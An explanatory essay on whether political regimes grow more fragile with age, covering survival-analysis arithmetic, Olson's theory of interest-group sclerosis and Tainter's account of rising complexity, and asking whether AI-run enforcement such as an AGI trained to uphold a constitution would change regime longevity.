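# Why regimes may grow more fragile with age, and whether AI-run enforcement would change that

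## What it means for a regime to age

Regime aging, also called senescence, is a rise in the chance that a political regime fails as it grows older. Scholars have proposed several causes. The economist Mancur Olson argued that organized interest groups accumulate in stable societies and slow them down. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies add offices and rules until maintaining them takes more resources than it yields. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argued that too many people end up competing for too few elite positions. Other accounts point to handovers of power or to fading belief in the rulers' right to rule. The opposing view is that regimes become less likely to fail with age, because rivals give up and obedience becomes a habit.

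Writers on artificial intelligence have more recently asked whether a government that handed its policing, administration and armed force to AI systems would escape these sources of decay or develop new ones. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a regime and what counts as aging.

### Leaders, regimes and states

A leader is a person. A regime is the group that governs and the rules by which it holds power. A state is the apparatus that the group controls, and it can pass from one regime to another.

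*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) catalogues the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policy. Informal rules count too, because many autocracies hide the real rules behind a façade of democratic institutions. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) defines a state broadly as centralized institutions that impose rules on the population of a bounded territory and extract resources from that population by coercion.

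The militants who assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981 hoped to end his regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime continued under the same rules. In Iran, the shah's fall in 1979 brought down the whole monarchy. Clerics and Revolutionary Guard commanders replaced the old elite, but the Iranian state survived. On February 28, 2026, Israeli and American airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later (Hafezi and McDowall 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). The son had not appeared in public by early June, but his written messages repeated his father's confrontational ideology (Space War, *Mojtaba Khamenei*), so in that respect, at least, the Islamic Republic outlived its leader.

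Regimes often survive a change of leader. Only about 45% of the leadership changes that Geddes and colleagues counted in autocracies ended the regime. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, half as long as the average regime. Under military rule, leaders fell at a rate of 16 to 20% a year and regimes at about 13%; in monarchies the rates were about 5% and 2%. Treating a dictator's fall as the end of the regime therefore makes autocracies look about half as durable as they are. Counting only democratization as the end is the opposite mistake. Iran has been autocratic continuously since 1925, but under two regimes, which this method would merge into a single very old one.

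Some cases are hard to classify. When one general overthrows another, Geddes and colleagues record only a change of leader if the newcomer belongs to the same inner circle, but a change of regime if the leadership group changes too, for instance from the officers of one ethnic group to those of another. Venezuela is a harder case. The United States captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. That looks like a succession within the regime, except that a foreign power forced it. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reports that her 180-day mandate ran out in July with no clarity about what would follow.

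Historical data on states have the same problem on a larger scale. Kemp's list covers more than 440 states over some 5,000 years, and he warns that an end date in it may mark the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's passage from republic to empire, or just the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. A change of dynasty ends a regime without ending China. A failure rate for "states" is therefore partly a failure rate for regimes, and nobody has yet worked out how large that part is.

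### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime fails in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. Few regimes fail at age 300, but only because few last that long, and the hazard rate at 300 applies only to those that do. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for this instant and may change in the next.

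A second quantity, the survival probability S(t), is the chance that a regime lasts at least t years from its founding. One formula connects the two:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Here H(t) is the cumulative hazard, which the statistician Germán Rodríguez describes in *Survival Models* as the sum of the risks faced between the start and time t. For a hazard of 0.5% a year over 200 years, the sum is 200 × 0.005 = 1, so the probability of survival is exp(−1), or about 0.37. Multiplying the yearly survival probabilities gives nearly the same result, since 0.995²⁰⁰ is also about 0.37.

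One imaginary regime has a constant hazard of 0.5% a year. Another starts out much safer, at 0.1%, but its hazard climbs evenly to 1% over 200 years and then stays level. The second regime's hazard averages 0.55% a year over those two centuries, so its cumulative hazard is 1.1 and its chance of lasting that long is exp(−1.1), or about 33%.

| | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 61% | 72% |
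| Chance of lasting 200 years | 37% | 33% |
| Having reached 200, chance of lasting another 100 | 61% | 37% |
| Having reached 200, average years remaining | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | about 1 in 150 | about 1 in 9,000 |

The aging regime has a lower hazard each year than the constant-hazard regime until about age 89, and it is still more likely to be standing at year 100, so an observer then would probably mistake it for the sturdier one. Even at year 200, their chances of having survived differ by only four percentage points. But by then the aging regime's prospects are far worse than at its founding, while those of the constant-hazard regime are unchanged.

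The hazard can also fall. Engineers often find what NIST describes as a bathtub-shaped curve, with many early failures, a long level stretch, and then a rise as parts wear out. In humans, the risk of dying doubles about every six to seven years, whereas in the historical states behind Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the hazard rises and then levels off after roughly two centuries. An earlier study of 42 empires, which Kemp cites, found no effect of age.

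If the hazard of failure falls fast enough as regimes age, some may never fail. Rodríguez points out that an event is certain to happen eventually only if its cumulative hazard grows without limit. Suppose that a regime begins with a hazard of 0.5% a year and that the hazard halves every century. Its cumulative hazard over all future time is then only about 0.72, and its chance of lasting forever is exp(−0.72), or about 49%. No one could know that a real regime's hazard follows such a curve, but the arithmetic shows that long-run survival depends heavily on whether the hazard rises or falls with age.

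### Aging and recurring risk

Aging, then, means that a regime's hazard rate rises with its own age, regardless of outside events. The number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, which Geddes and colleagues connect with the end of superpower support. A party that took power in 1949 was 40 years old in 1989, and its hazard rate may well have risen that year, but the end of the Cold War could explain the rise even if age had no effect. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to compare old and young regimes in the same period.

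Outside shocks can still play a part in aging. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, quoted by Washington State University, says that the immediate causes of collapse are often only triggers, whose effect depends on the society's internal dynamics. Suppose a serious shock, such as a famine or a lost war, has a 5% chance of striking each year, whatever the regime's age. If it topples a young regime 2% of the time and an old one 20% of the time, the yearly hazard rises from 0.1% to 1%, as in the table, even though shocks have not become more frequent.

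A recurring risk returns at intervals without growing worse. Suppose power in a regime changes hands every 20 years, and each handover has a 10% chance of bringing the regime down. When risk is concentrated at separate moments, each moment adds −ln(1 − h) to the cumulative hazard, where h is the chance of failure at that moment. Stanford University's *Survival analysis* gives this formula. Each handover therefore adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, which averages about 0.53% a year over 20 years. The regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten handovers, close to the 37% chance of surviving the same two centuries at a constant risk of 0.5% a year.

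This regime does not age, because the hazard at each handover is no higher than at the one before. The hazard is zero for most of each reign and jumps at the handover, so someone who watched only the last years of an old king might believe that the regime was decaying. The regime would be aging if later handovers were riskier, for example if the chance of failure were 10% at the first, 12% at the second, and so on up to 28% at the tenth. The chance of surviving all ten would then drop to about 12%.

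Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction, making regimes seem to grow safer with age because the fragile ones fall first. Suppose half of all new regimes have a constant hazard of 2% a year and the other half 0.2%. The average is 1.1% at first. After a century most of the fragile regimes have gone, and the average among the survivors is below 0.5%, although no regime has become safer. A falling average hazard is therefore weak evidence that regimes become safer with age, and a rising one is stronger evidence of aging than it looks, because it has risen even though the loss of fragile regimes pulls it down.

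### Three tests for a theory of aging

Plenty of things are bad for regimes without making them age. A theory of aging has to identify a cause that passes three tests:

1. Does the cause accumulate with the regime's age?
2. Does it raise the chance that the regime fails, and not merely lower economic growth?
3. Can the regime reset it without ending itself?

The most obvious requirement for a cause of aging is that it accumulates. A regime must have more of it at 150 years old than at 50, and the years in between must be the reason. A hostile neighbor or a poor harvest may destroy a regime at any age, and a flaw in the founding bargain is there from the first day, so these can make the hazard high without making it rise with age.

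Decline and collapse may be separate processes, but they sound so closely related that the test about failure is easy to skip. A regime can preside over a stagnant economy for generations if nobody is in a position to remove it, and stagnation may weaken its opponents as much as its police. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded that even economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that the data behind that conclusion recorded only the end of autocracy itself. The result therefore shows that crises fail to bring democracy, but leaves open whether they replace one dictatorship with another. An argument that slow growth raises a regime's risk of collapse needs separate evidence linking the two.

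A regime can reset its aging by undoing the build-up, for instance by dissolving privileged bodies, closing offices or admitting outsiders to the elite. NIST notes that a repair may leave a machine as good as new, better, or worse, and political reform seems to have much the same range of outcomes. If the aging regime in the table returned its hazard to 0.1% every 50 years, and the hazard then climbed again at the old pace, its chance of lasting 200 years would be about 65% instead of 33%.

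The qualification "without ending itself" is needed because a thorough enough reform is a change of regime. Geddes and colleagues count a regime as over when the ruling group changes the basic rules enough that leaders can come from a different group, even if no one overthrows it by force. In a University of Exeter news release, the climate scientist Tim Lenton describes past societies that came through crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process." Some of those reinventions were presumably resets, and others ended the regime.

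### AI-run enforcement

AI-run enforcement means that AI systems replace human officials and soldiers in policing, surveillance, administration and the use of armed force. The replacement can be partial. A police force that uses face-recognition software still depends on officers, who can refuse an order, take a bribe or go home. When the replacement is complete, AI systems carry out every decision, though humans may still make the decisions.

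In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill outlines a regime in which humans would play almost no part. Its founders would write a constitution and train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across intellectual work, to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. They would give the AGI the power to do so and store copies in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Later versions would learn and change in use, so the original could be reloaded from time to time to check them for drift. MacAskill argues that this arrangement could run indefinitely.

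How long such a regime could last depends on whether its hazard would rise with age. At a constant yearly hazard of 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the hazard climbs to 1% over the first two centuries and stays there, the chance is about one in 9,000. The regime's early decades would look much the same in either case, so the answer has to come from what causes aging and whether those causes depend on human enforcers.

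## The view that organized interest groups accumulate in stable societies

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Mancur Olson tried to explain why some rich countries grew so much faster than others after the Second World War. He attributed much of the difference to lobbies, unions, cartels and professional associations, which he argued multiply the longer a society goes without a great upheaval. He called these groups distributional coalitions because they seek a larger share of existing wealth for their members instead of adding to it, and he called the resulting slowdown institutional sclerosis. Economists have tested this theory of growth for forty years, but there is far less research on whether sclerosis also causes regimes to fall.

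### How groups form and why they last

The argument starts from Olson's earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If an association of steel firms wins a tariff, every steel firm can charge more, including the firms that paid nothing toward the campaign. Each firm would therefore prefer to let the others pay. Economists call this free riding, and in a large group it can stop an organization from forming, however much the members would gain from it.

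Small groups organize more easily than large ones. In *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, a book about Sweden, Olson gives the example of an industry with three firms of about the same size. Each firm gets about a third of anything the industry wins from the government, which is usually reason enough to act. Each would also notice if another stopped contributing.

Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which reward individuals who join or punish those who refuse. A union may enforce a closed shop, in which only members can work. The Illinois Farm Bureau sold farmers cheap car insurance and also lobbied, as the economist David Henderson recounts in a profile of Olson for Econlib. Such arrangements take some luck and, for most groups, a long time. Olson liked to cite Jimmy Hoffa, who later became a powerful American union leader. When Hoffa was a young warehouse worker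 in Michigan, he and his collaborators went on strike just as a load of strawberries arrived on a hot June day. The company gave in before the fruit could rot.

The order in which groups organized fits this account fairly well. Adam Smith was already complaining about collusion among merchants and manufacturers in 1776, when ordinary laborers had little organization. The professions organized before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones.

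Organized groups rarely disband, because their officers would lose their jobs and influence, and the selective incentives keep members from leaving. So a stable society gains groups faster than it loses them. Suppose a country has 100 interests that could organize, each with a 2% chance of doing so each year, and no group ever disbands. The country will have about 64 organized groups after 50 years, 87 after 100 and 95 after 150. Unless new industries keep creating new interests, most of the accumulation happens in the first century, and a regime that grew fragile for this reason would do so quickly at first and more slowly later.

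### What a privilege costs and who pays

If a group whose members earn 1% of national income spends money to make the whole country richer, its members pay the full cost and receive about 1% of the benefit. They come out ahead only if society gains at least $100 for every dollar they spend. If the group instead wins a privilege, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, its members keep the whole gain and bear about 1% of the damage. Olson (1986), in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, concluded that such a group has reason to keep seeking privileges until national income falls by about 100 times what the group receives.

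More generally, let s be the group's share of national income, G what the privilege brings in, and L the fall in national income. The privilege is worth having as long as

G > s × L, which is the same as L/G < 1/s

A tariff that brings the 1% group $10 million and costs the country $500 million leaves the group $5 million ahead. Olson contrasted this with an encompassing group, whose members earn a large part of national income. If they earn half, the same tariff costs them $250 million, and they would refuse any privilege that cost the country more than twice what it brought them. They may still take from the other half of society, but they have good reason to keep the cost to the country low.

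The ratio of 100 is the most a narrow group would tolerate, and real privileges may cost far less. Even so, narrow groups can easily leave one another worse off. Suppose there are 50 of them, each with 1% of national income and a privilege worth $10 million that costs the country $200 million. The country loses $10 billion, so each group gives up about $100 million to gain $10 million. Yet a group that surrendered its own privilege would lose $10 million and recover only $2 million. Olson compared such groups to wrestlers in a china shop, who "destroy more than they carry away," in Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a magazine summary of the book.

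The groups also slow decisions and the adoption of new technology. A coalition has to bargain among its own members before it can act, so it decides more slowly than a single firm would, and its agenda fills up. It tends to fix prices rather than quantities, because members can check one another's prices more easily. A new machine or method upsets the bargain, and members who did well under it have reason to resist the change. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* connects these points with the journalist Ezra Klein's complaints about American public works. Klein's smallest example is the parklet, a seating area built over parking spaces. Officials raised sensible concerns about fire safety, disabled access and lost parking revenue, but almost everyone disliked the result.

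Olson came to doubt that encompassing groups last, which weakens the case for them as a cure. Suppose one union represents every worker in a country, and the car industry has an exceptionally good year. Car workers would gain from a wage above the national rate and bear only a small part of the resulting loss, so their branch would have reason to press for it inside the union. Anyone who wanted to lead the union would need the branches' votes. The Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck pointed out to Olson that Sweden's main union federation had backed subsidies for shipyards, which were not in the interest of Swedish workers as a whole. Political parties hold together better in winner-take-all elections, since a party of car manufacturers could never win the American presidency. If a ruler forced all the lobbies into one official organization, they might keep lobbying within it, as the union's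 branches do.

### Germany, Japan and the effect of defeat

If stability lets coalitions accumulate, a catastrophe should remove them. Olson argued that totalitarian rule and then Allied occupation removed them in Germany and Japan, and that some of the organizations formed there after the war were relatively encompassing. Britain, with the longest record of stability and freedom from invasion, grew more slowly than any comparable country. South Korea and Taiwan grew fast because Japan, as their colonial ruler, had not let them develop independent organizations.

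Destroying existing interest groups is not enough to produce fast economic growth, because constant upheaval creates new openings for groups to seek favors. The theory therefore implies that growth should be fastest after a recent upheaval that people expect to be the last for a long time.

Sweden and France fit the theory less neatly. Sweden stayed out of the war with its organizations intact and still grew well, which Olson explained by the breadth of those organizations. France had many union members, but communist, socialist and Catholic unions competed in the same workplaces, so none could monopolize the labor supply. Both explanations are plausible, but they support a complaint reported in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (Lane and Ersson, 1986) that the theory's defenders could always save it by adding another hypothesis.

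The later slowdowns in Germany and Japan are ambiguous for the same reason. Japan's economy grew by 10.7% a year between 1961 and 1970, against 2.8% in Britain, but by the 1990s Japanese growth was little more than 1% a year. West Germany slowed earlier. In Lane and Ersson's figures for 1961 to 1983, it was in the slowest-growing group of rich countries, below 3.3% a year, together with Britain and the United States. Olson attributed the rise in West German unemployment since the 1950s mainly to new cartels among firms and workers, and a return of the coalitions is one possible explanation for the slowdown.

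Both countries may instead have slowed because they had finished catching up. A country that starts behind can grow quickly by copying methods that others have worked out, and it slows down when there is less left to copy. Lane and Ersson found that the countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, tended to grow faster the poorer they had been in 1957. *Macroeconomic, Political and Institutional Factors of Economic Growth* (Zhorayev and He, 2022) tests institutional sclerosis on the most recent two decades and likewise reports the effect of a low starting income as its most robust result. The slowdown would probably have come even if no lobby had formed in either country, so it gives Olson little support.

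### Collusion among Soviet managers

Olson at first thought that an autocrat who bans unions and lobbies might avoid the accumulation of interest groups and even have an advantage. A dictator who takes a large share of everything the country produces has an encompassing interest in its economy, so if he expects to stay in power, he has reason to let output grow. Murrell and Olson found in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies* that these economies performed relatively well in the early postwar years, given how much catching up they had to do, and then fell behind the market economies over time.

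Murrell and Olson explained the decline by collusion among the dictator's own subordinates. A planner in Moscow could not know how much steel a mill could produce or how many workers it needed, and had to ask the people who ran it. They had good reason to understate the mill's capacity and overstate the workers it needed, since an easier plan left more output in their hands. A manager who lied alone risked exposure by a rival or an official. Managers and officials who covered for one another were much safer, and with time they learned whom they could trust. These groups were small, so they needed no dues, offices or selective incentives, and a ban on lobbying did not affect them. In a market economy, prices would have exposed some of the deception, but according to Living Economics, a teaching site, the Soviet state had suppressed the markets that could have provided an independent check.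 Murrell and Olson concluded that sclerosis became worse under planning than in market economies.

In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2002) reports that the Soviet center employed accountants, market inspectors and transport police, but still could not measure output particularly well because producers haggled over how to define it. Enterprises also kept more workers than they needed. Officials who suspected this changed the incentives instead of inspecting more closely, which suggests that monitoring how hard people worked cost too much. As far as the archives show, the central planning staff reported truthfully to the dictator, so the misreporting came from lower down, in the ministries and factories.

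In *Power and Prosperity*, published in 2000 after his death, Olson extended this account to the end of the regime. He argued that by the late 1980s, managers, bureaucrats and workers shared control of the state enterprises the government relied on for most of its revenue, and almost nothing reached the government. He thought the most important reason for the collapse of communism was that its governments "were broke." Replacing the managers and inspectors with AI systems would remove these colluders, but the people who own and maintain the systems might form groups of their own.

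### What the statistical tests found

Olson tested his theory statistically by comparing American states. He dated each state from its admission to the Union, except for the former Confederate states, which he dated from the end of the Civil War, arguing that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. Older states had more labor union members and grew more slowly, and states with more union members had slower income growth.

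The data came from the 1960s, however, when people and industry were moving south and west for many reasons. Wallis and Oates (1988), in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in with Age?*, repeated the analysis with panel data on the states over the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have relatively large governments, the opposite of what one might expect if lobbies had been extracting favors for longer in older states. Only one version of their test supported Olson, and it attributed all migration to the forces in his theory. A family may have moved from Ohio to Arizona because of a sclerotic economy or because of the weather, and the data cannot easily separate the two reasons.

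The same difficulty affects a newer study from the Mercatus Center, a policy institute. *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* uses differences in state age to isolate the effect of regulation, and reports that 10% more restrictions cut a typical state's yearly growth by about one-seventh, for example from 3% to 2.6%. The method assumes that older states accumulate more rules because interest groups demand them, and that age affects growth only through those rules. If age is also correlated with climate, old industries or migration, the estimate will include their effects as well as regulation's. The study is also rather circular as evidence for Olson, because its method assumes the accumulation he described.

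Comparisons between countries support this view more strongly. Lane and Ersson studied 24 OECD countries using an index of how long each had kept its political institutions intact. They found that longer continuity was associated with slower growth and mattered more than starting income. But the index includes a measure of how early a country modernized, so it may partly reflect which countries industrialized first. They found only a slight effect from trade unions, the coalitions that are easiest to measure. Coates and Heckelman (2003), in *Interest Groups and Investment*, counted the interest groups in 42 countries and found support for the view that these groups reduce investment in physical capital, but only within the OECD.

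Grier and Munger (2006), in *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth*, come closest to the question of aging because they measured the age of the regime itself. They used 5,866 yearly observations from 134 countries between 1950 and 2003, and let the effect of age differ between autocracies and other regimes. The democracies that Olson had worried about showed little sclerosis, and their growth improved slowly with age for 75 to 100 years. In autocracies, the boost to growth from age rose to around 1.2 percentage points a year by about year 35, then shrank to an estimated 0.2 points by year 70.

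That looks much like the story of Soviet collusion. But Grier and Munger did not examine how age affects growth, so something other than collusion may explain the decline. They also fitted a curve that can bend only once, so the figure for very old autocracies depends partly on that choice. And they compared countries with one another, so autocracies that reach 70 years may have grown slowly all along.

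Reviews of the literature differ in how strongly they support the theory. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 works from the theory's first 25 years and judged it "generally but certainly not universally supported." Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, ran a meta-regression, which tests whether differences in the design of earlier studies explain their conflicting results. She concluded that the theory is too broad for econometric methods to cover and that a proper test must also examine institutions.

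As an account of aging, this view is weakest in its claim that groups accumulate. Heckelman found that only a handful of studies had directly tested whether stable societies gather more groups. Most tested only whether stability was related to economic growth. Counting groups may not settle the question either. In *The Construction of Interest Communities*, Lowery, Gray and Monogan compared Olson's account with a rival one in which the political environment limits how many groups can survive. They argued that counts supporting one theory will almost inevitably support the other. The difference matters because a limit on the number of groups would eventually stop this kind of aging.

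Olson also counts a society's age from the upheaval that destroyed its organizations, whereas a regime's age is counted from when a new group took power. In West Germany the two happened at roughly the same time. But if a general seizes power and leaves the guilds, banks and ministries alone, the regime is new while the organizations are old, and if Olson is right, the regime will be sclerotic from the start.

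### Whether a regime can clear the groups away

Most of Olson's examples of renewal went badly for the regime in power. Germany and Japan grew quickly after losing the Second World War. Japan's earlier burst of growth, after 1868, followed the overthrow of the shogun, the military ruler whose government had protected many of the old privileges.

But Olson also described a peaceful method: widening the market. When a customs union or national government abolished local trade barriers in preindustrial Europe, buyers could get goods from places where the guilds had no power. Decisions also moved to a larger jurisdiction, where a town guild was too small to have much influence and a bigger lobby took time to build. He credited this mechanism with fast growth in the German customs union in the nineteenth century and among the six founders of the European Common Market in the 1960s. The effect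 is temporary because larger lobbies eventually form, and a country that already trades freely with everyone cannot use the method again.

Britain was Olson's leading example of sclerosis, but Rosser points out in *The Rise and Decline of Mancur Olson's View* that Margaret Thatcher's governments broke the power of entrenched interests just as Olson's book was coming out, without an invasion or a revolution. Olson largely avoided discussing this in his later work. If Rosser is right, a regime can reverse this kind of aging without ending itself, at least when an election can bring in a government that owes the old groups nothing. A Soviet leader was in a worse position because he had to break up collusion among managers and officials by giving orders to those same people.

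### From slow growth to a fallen regime

Nearly all of this evidence concerns economic growth, and regimes can survive long periods of weak growth. Olson dates the start of Britain's relative decline to the last two decades of the nineteenth century, and its political system survived a hundred years of it. Japan's postwar constitution has survived the long slowdown since 1990, and North Korea's regime survived a famine. These cases show that slow growth is far from sufficient to topple a regime. It may still raise the risk, since a regime can face a higher risk for decades and survive by luck.

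A correlation between slow growth and regime failure would be hard to interpret, because a regime's approaching failure could itself slow growth. Olson himself argued that an autocrat who expects to fall soon will confiscate whatever he can, since he will not be there to tax what the owners would have produced later.

The best candidate for a link is revenue. A government that cannot collect it cannot pay its police, and Olson thought this happened to the Soviet Union. Harrison's dates fit this explanation poorly. Soviet output per person rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987. Growth slowed markedly in the mid-1970s but stayed above zero until the economy began to shrink in 1990, after which real incomes fell by a third in four years. The budget deficit widened after 1985, but Harrison argues that the leadership largely caused this itself. He also observes that economic models of lobbying and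 corruption typically explain slow growth rather than collapse. He cites one exception, a model in which favor-seekers can take over quite suddenly if a supply shock hits a country that defends property poorly, but replies that nobody has explained why the Soviet state would suddenly have stopped defending its own property.

Slow decisions are another possible link, and perhaps a more promising one. A regime that needs two years of bargaining to respond to a food shortage is more likely to fall than one that needs two weeks, even if both economies had been growing at the same rate. As a regime aged, shocks would be no more frequent, but each would be more likely to bring it down. This is a reasonable inference from Olson's account of crowded agendas, but the growth studies can't test it because they measure growth rather than regime survival.

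In Harrison's own model, workers and managers comply as long as the dictator can afford to monitor them and they believe he will punish disobedience. Output can stay high for decades, then fall abruptly if monitoring becomes too expensive or the threat stops being credible. He argues that the strikes of 1989 set off the Soviet collapse. Collusion among managers could well have contributed by raising the cost of finding out the truth. If so, it weakened the regime, but slow growth had little to do with it.

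## The view that solving problems makes a state too complex to maintain

In Harrison's model of the Soviet economy, a dictatorship can fail because monitoring its workers becomes too expensive. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, argued more broadly that states deal with problems by adding offices, rules and specialists, which they seldom remove. Each addition tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before, until upkeep has absorbed the reserves the state would need in a crisis. Tainter meant the argument to cover small farming confederations as well as empires, and he applied it in detail to Rome, the lowland Maya and the Chaco settlements of the American Southwest.

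### Why later solutions cost more

Before fossil fuels, feeding more officials and soldiers mostly meant that farmers worked harder, so a more complex society required more work per person. The extra work was often worthwhile. For example, the benefit of an irrigation office that prevents one famine may far exceed the work needed to support it.

But a government usually tries the cheap solutions first. It relies on part-time leaders before full-time ones, and on one general official before a staff of specialists. Tainter sees the same pattern in medicine. The research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, but the remaining diseases are harder to cure, and each cure adds less to average life expectancy.

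"Once developed, complex social features are rarely dropped," he writes, and legal codes and large software systems tend to grow similarly. Some of the spending only keeps things as they are. An arms race, for example, makes both sides spend more without making either safer. Roman emperors gave the city's poor free grain, but the recipients soon regarded it as the minimum, so a new emperor had to offer more just to prevent a revolt.

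Tainter draws the result as a curve, with complexity along the bottom and its benefits up the side. The curve rises steeply, flattens to a peak and then falls. As an invented example, suppose a state with c offices gets benefits worth 4c − c²/50 thousand tons of grain, and each office takes a thousand tons a year to maintain.

| Offices | Benefits | Upkeep | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
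| 75 | 187.5 | 75 | 112.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | 187.5 | 125 | 62.5 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Tainter says the danger starts when each addition begins to bring in less than the last. That seems too early. In this example, every office brings in less than the one before, yet the surplus keeps growing up to the 75th. The state becomes fragile when its surplus drops below the size of the shocks it can expect. With 100 offices it can survive a famine that takes 80,000 tons, but with 125 the same famine would ruin it, even though famines have become no more frequent.

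With 150 offices, the state gets the same benefits as it did with 50 and has nothing left over after paying for them. Tainter thinks a province may do better on its own by then. Its farmers can bring the state down without rebelling, by declining to defend it.

### Roman soldiers and Roman silver

Conquest paid well under the Roman Republic. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the yearly budget to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria raised it to 340 million. But Rome could loot each treasury only once, and then had to garrison the province for centuries. By the time of Augustus, the first emperor, most of the remaining neighbors were too poor or too strong to be worth conquering.

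Augustus ran a small government. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series on a history blog, puts the central administration of the first century at a few hundred senior officials for about 50 million people, with local governments handling most daily business. The army was the main expense. Augustus kept 25 legions and paid each legionary 225 silver denarii a year.

Nero began reducing the silver in the denarius in AD 64, first from 98% to 93% according to Tainter (2006), *Social complexity and sustainability*. Under Septimius Severus (193–211), the coin averaged 58% silver. Severus also raised a legionary's pay to 400 denarii, and by 235 it had reached 750. The coin's lower silver content partly offset these raises. Leaving aside changes in the coin's weight, 400 of Severus's denarii held about as much silver as 238 of the old ones, so his soldiers earned only about 6% more silver than those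 of Augustus.

The army did grow, from just over 300,000 soldiers before 235 to between 500,000 and 600,000 under Diocletian and Constantine and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, according to estimates Tainter cites. The civil service passed 30,000 in the fifth century, but the enlarged administration cost only about as much as two or three extra legions. Rome's growing burden was therefore mostly a bigger army, and doubling an army does not obviously double its complexity. A skeptic could say that Rome simply faced more dangerous enemies. This matters little to Tainter, because the extra troops conquered nothing and at best preserved what the empire already had.

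By the 260s the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver. A modius of wheat, about nine liters, cost half a denarius in the second century and more than 10,000 in Egypt in 338. The government turned to forced labor and taxes in kind. Diocletian's land tax did not vary with the harvest, and owners owed it even on fields that nobody farmed. Under Valens (364–378), between a third and half of the arable land in some provinces was out of use. Tainter mainly blames the taxes. Exhausted soil cannot be the whole explanation, because farmers also abandoned land in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil every year.

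His best evidence of growing fragility comes from comparing the shocks Rome faced at different times. The invasions of the first decade of the fifth century were disastrous, yet they were smaller than the ones the emperors Claudius II and Probus had defeated in the late third century. The Republic had earlier survived defeats by Hannibal that were worse, relative to its size and wealth, than the defeat at Hadrianople in 378, which gravely weakened the empire.

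Two other facts fit this view less well. First, at least 27 recognized emperors held power between 235 and 284, whereas Diocletian, who perhaps doubled the bureaucracy, ruled for 21 years and retired. The West then lasted until 476, so the added complexity may have extended its life by most of two centuries. Second, the East inherited the same system of government and survived. Its budget was about three times the West's, and its northern frontier was less than half as long. Tainter replies that the East could better afford its complexity. That is plausible, but it means that wealth and geography did much to determine which half fell.

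### A society that can only appoint administrators

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned Tainter's argument into a simulation. Their society has 400 nodes, each standing for something like a family line, with random links between them. All of them start as laborers. An administrator produces nothing, but any laborer with a direct link to one becomes more productive. Total output in each time step is

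E = R × (L + C^φ)

Here L is the number of laborers without a link to an administrator, C is the number with such a link, and φ, which is above 1, measures how much coordination helps. R, the yield of the resource they all harvest, varies at random and is usually close to 1. A low value of R represents a shock.

In the model by Schunck and colleagues, the society appoints another administrator whenever output per node falls below a fixed requirement, choosing the coordinated laborer with the most links. Early appointees bring many laborers under coordination, so output rises. Later ones reach hardly any new laborers, and each appointment removes a producer. Schunck and colleagues say collapse begins when adding an administrator lowers output. It is complete when all 400 nodes are administrators and output is zero.

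The figures below use the equation to work out how the trap closes. They take φ as 1.05, the value in the paper's main example, set the requirement at one unit per node, and assume that every remaining laborer is linked to an administrator.

| Administrators | Output when R = 1 | Chance of a shortfall in each step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 504 | 3% |
| 50 | 469 | 9% |
| 75 | 434 | 29% |
| 100 | 399 | 100% |

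Shocks are equally likely in every row, so this society ages in the strict sense. Once it has about 100 administrators, it falls short even in a perfect step. From then on it appoints another at every step, and it runs out of laborers about 300 steps later.

The benefit of coordination, φ, affected how long the society lasted more than any other setting that Schunck and colleagues varied. Milder shocks or a lower requirement also made it last longer. The network needed a minimum density of links, because an administrator with few links helps few laborers, but links beyond that minimum made little difference.

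They also let nodes switch roles at random. If an average of at least one of the 400 nodes switched in each step, the society usually avoided complete collapse for a very long time. Lower rates of switching could hasten collapse, because as long as most nodes are laborers, random switching mostly creates administrators.

Survival means rather little in this model, however, because an energy shortfall has no effect except to add an administrator. In one run with frequent switching, the society settled with slightly more than half its nodes as administrators, and for thousands of steps it produced about half the energy it needed. A real population with half the energy it needed would starve, flee or revolt.

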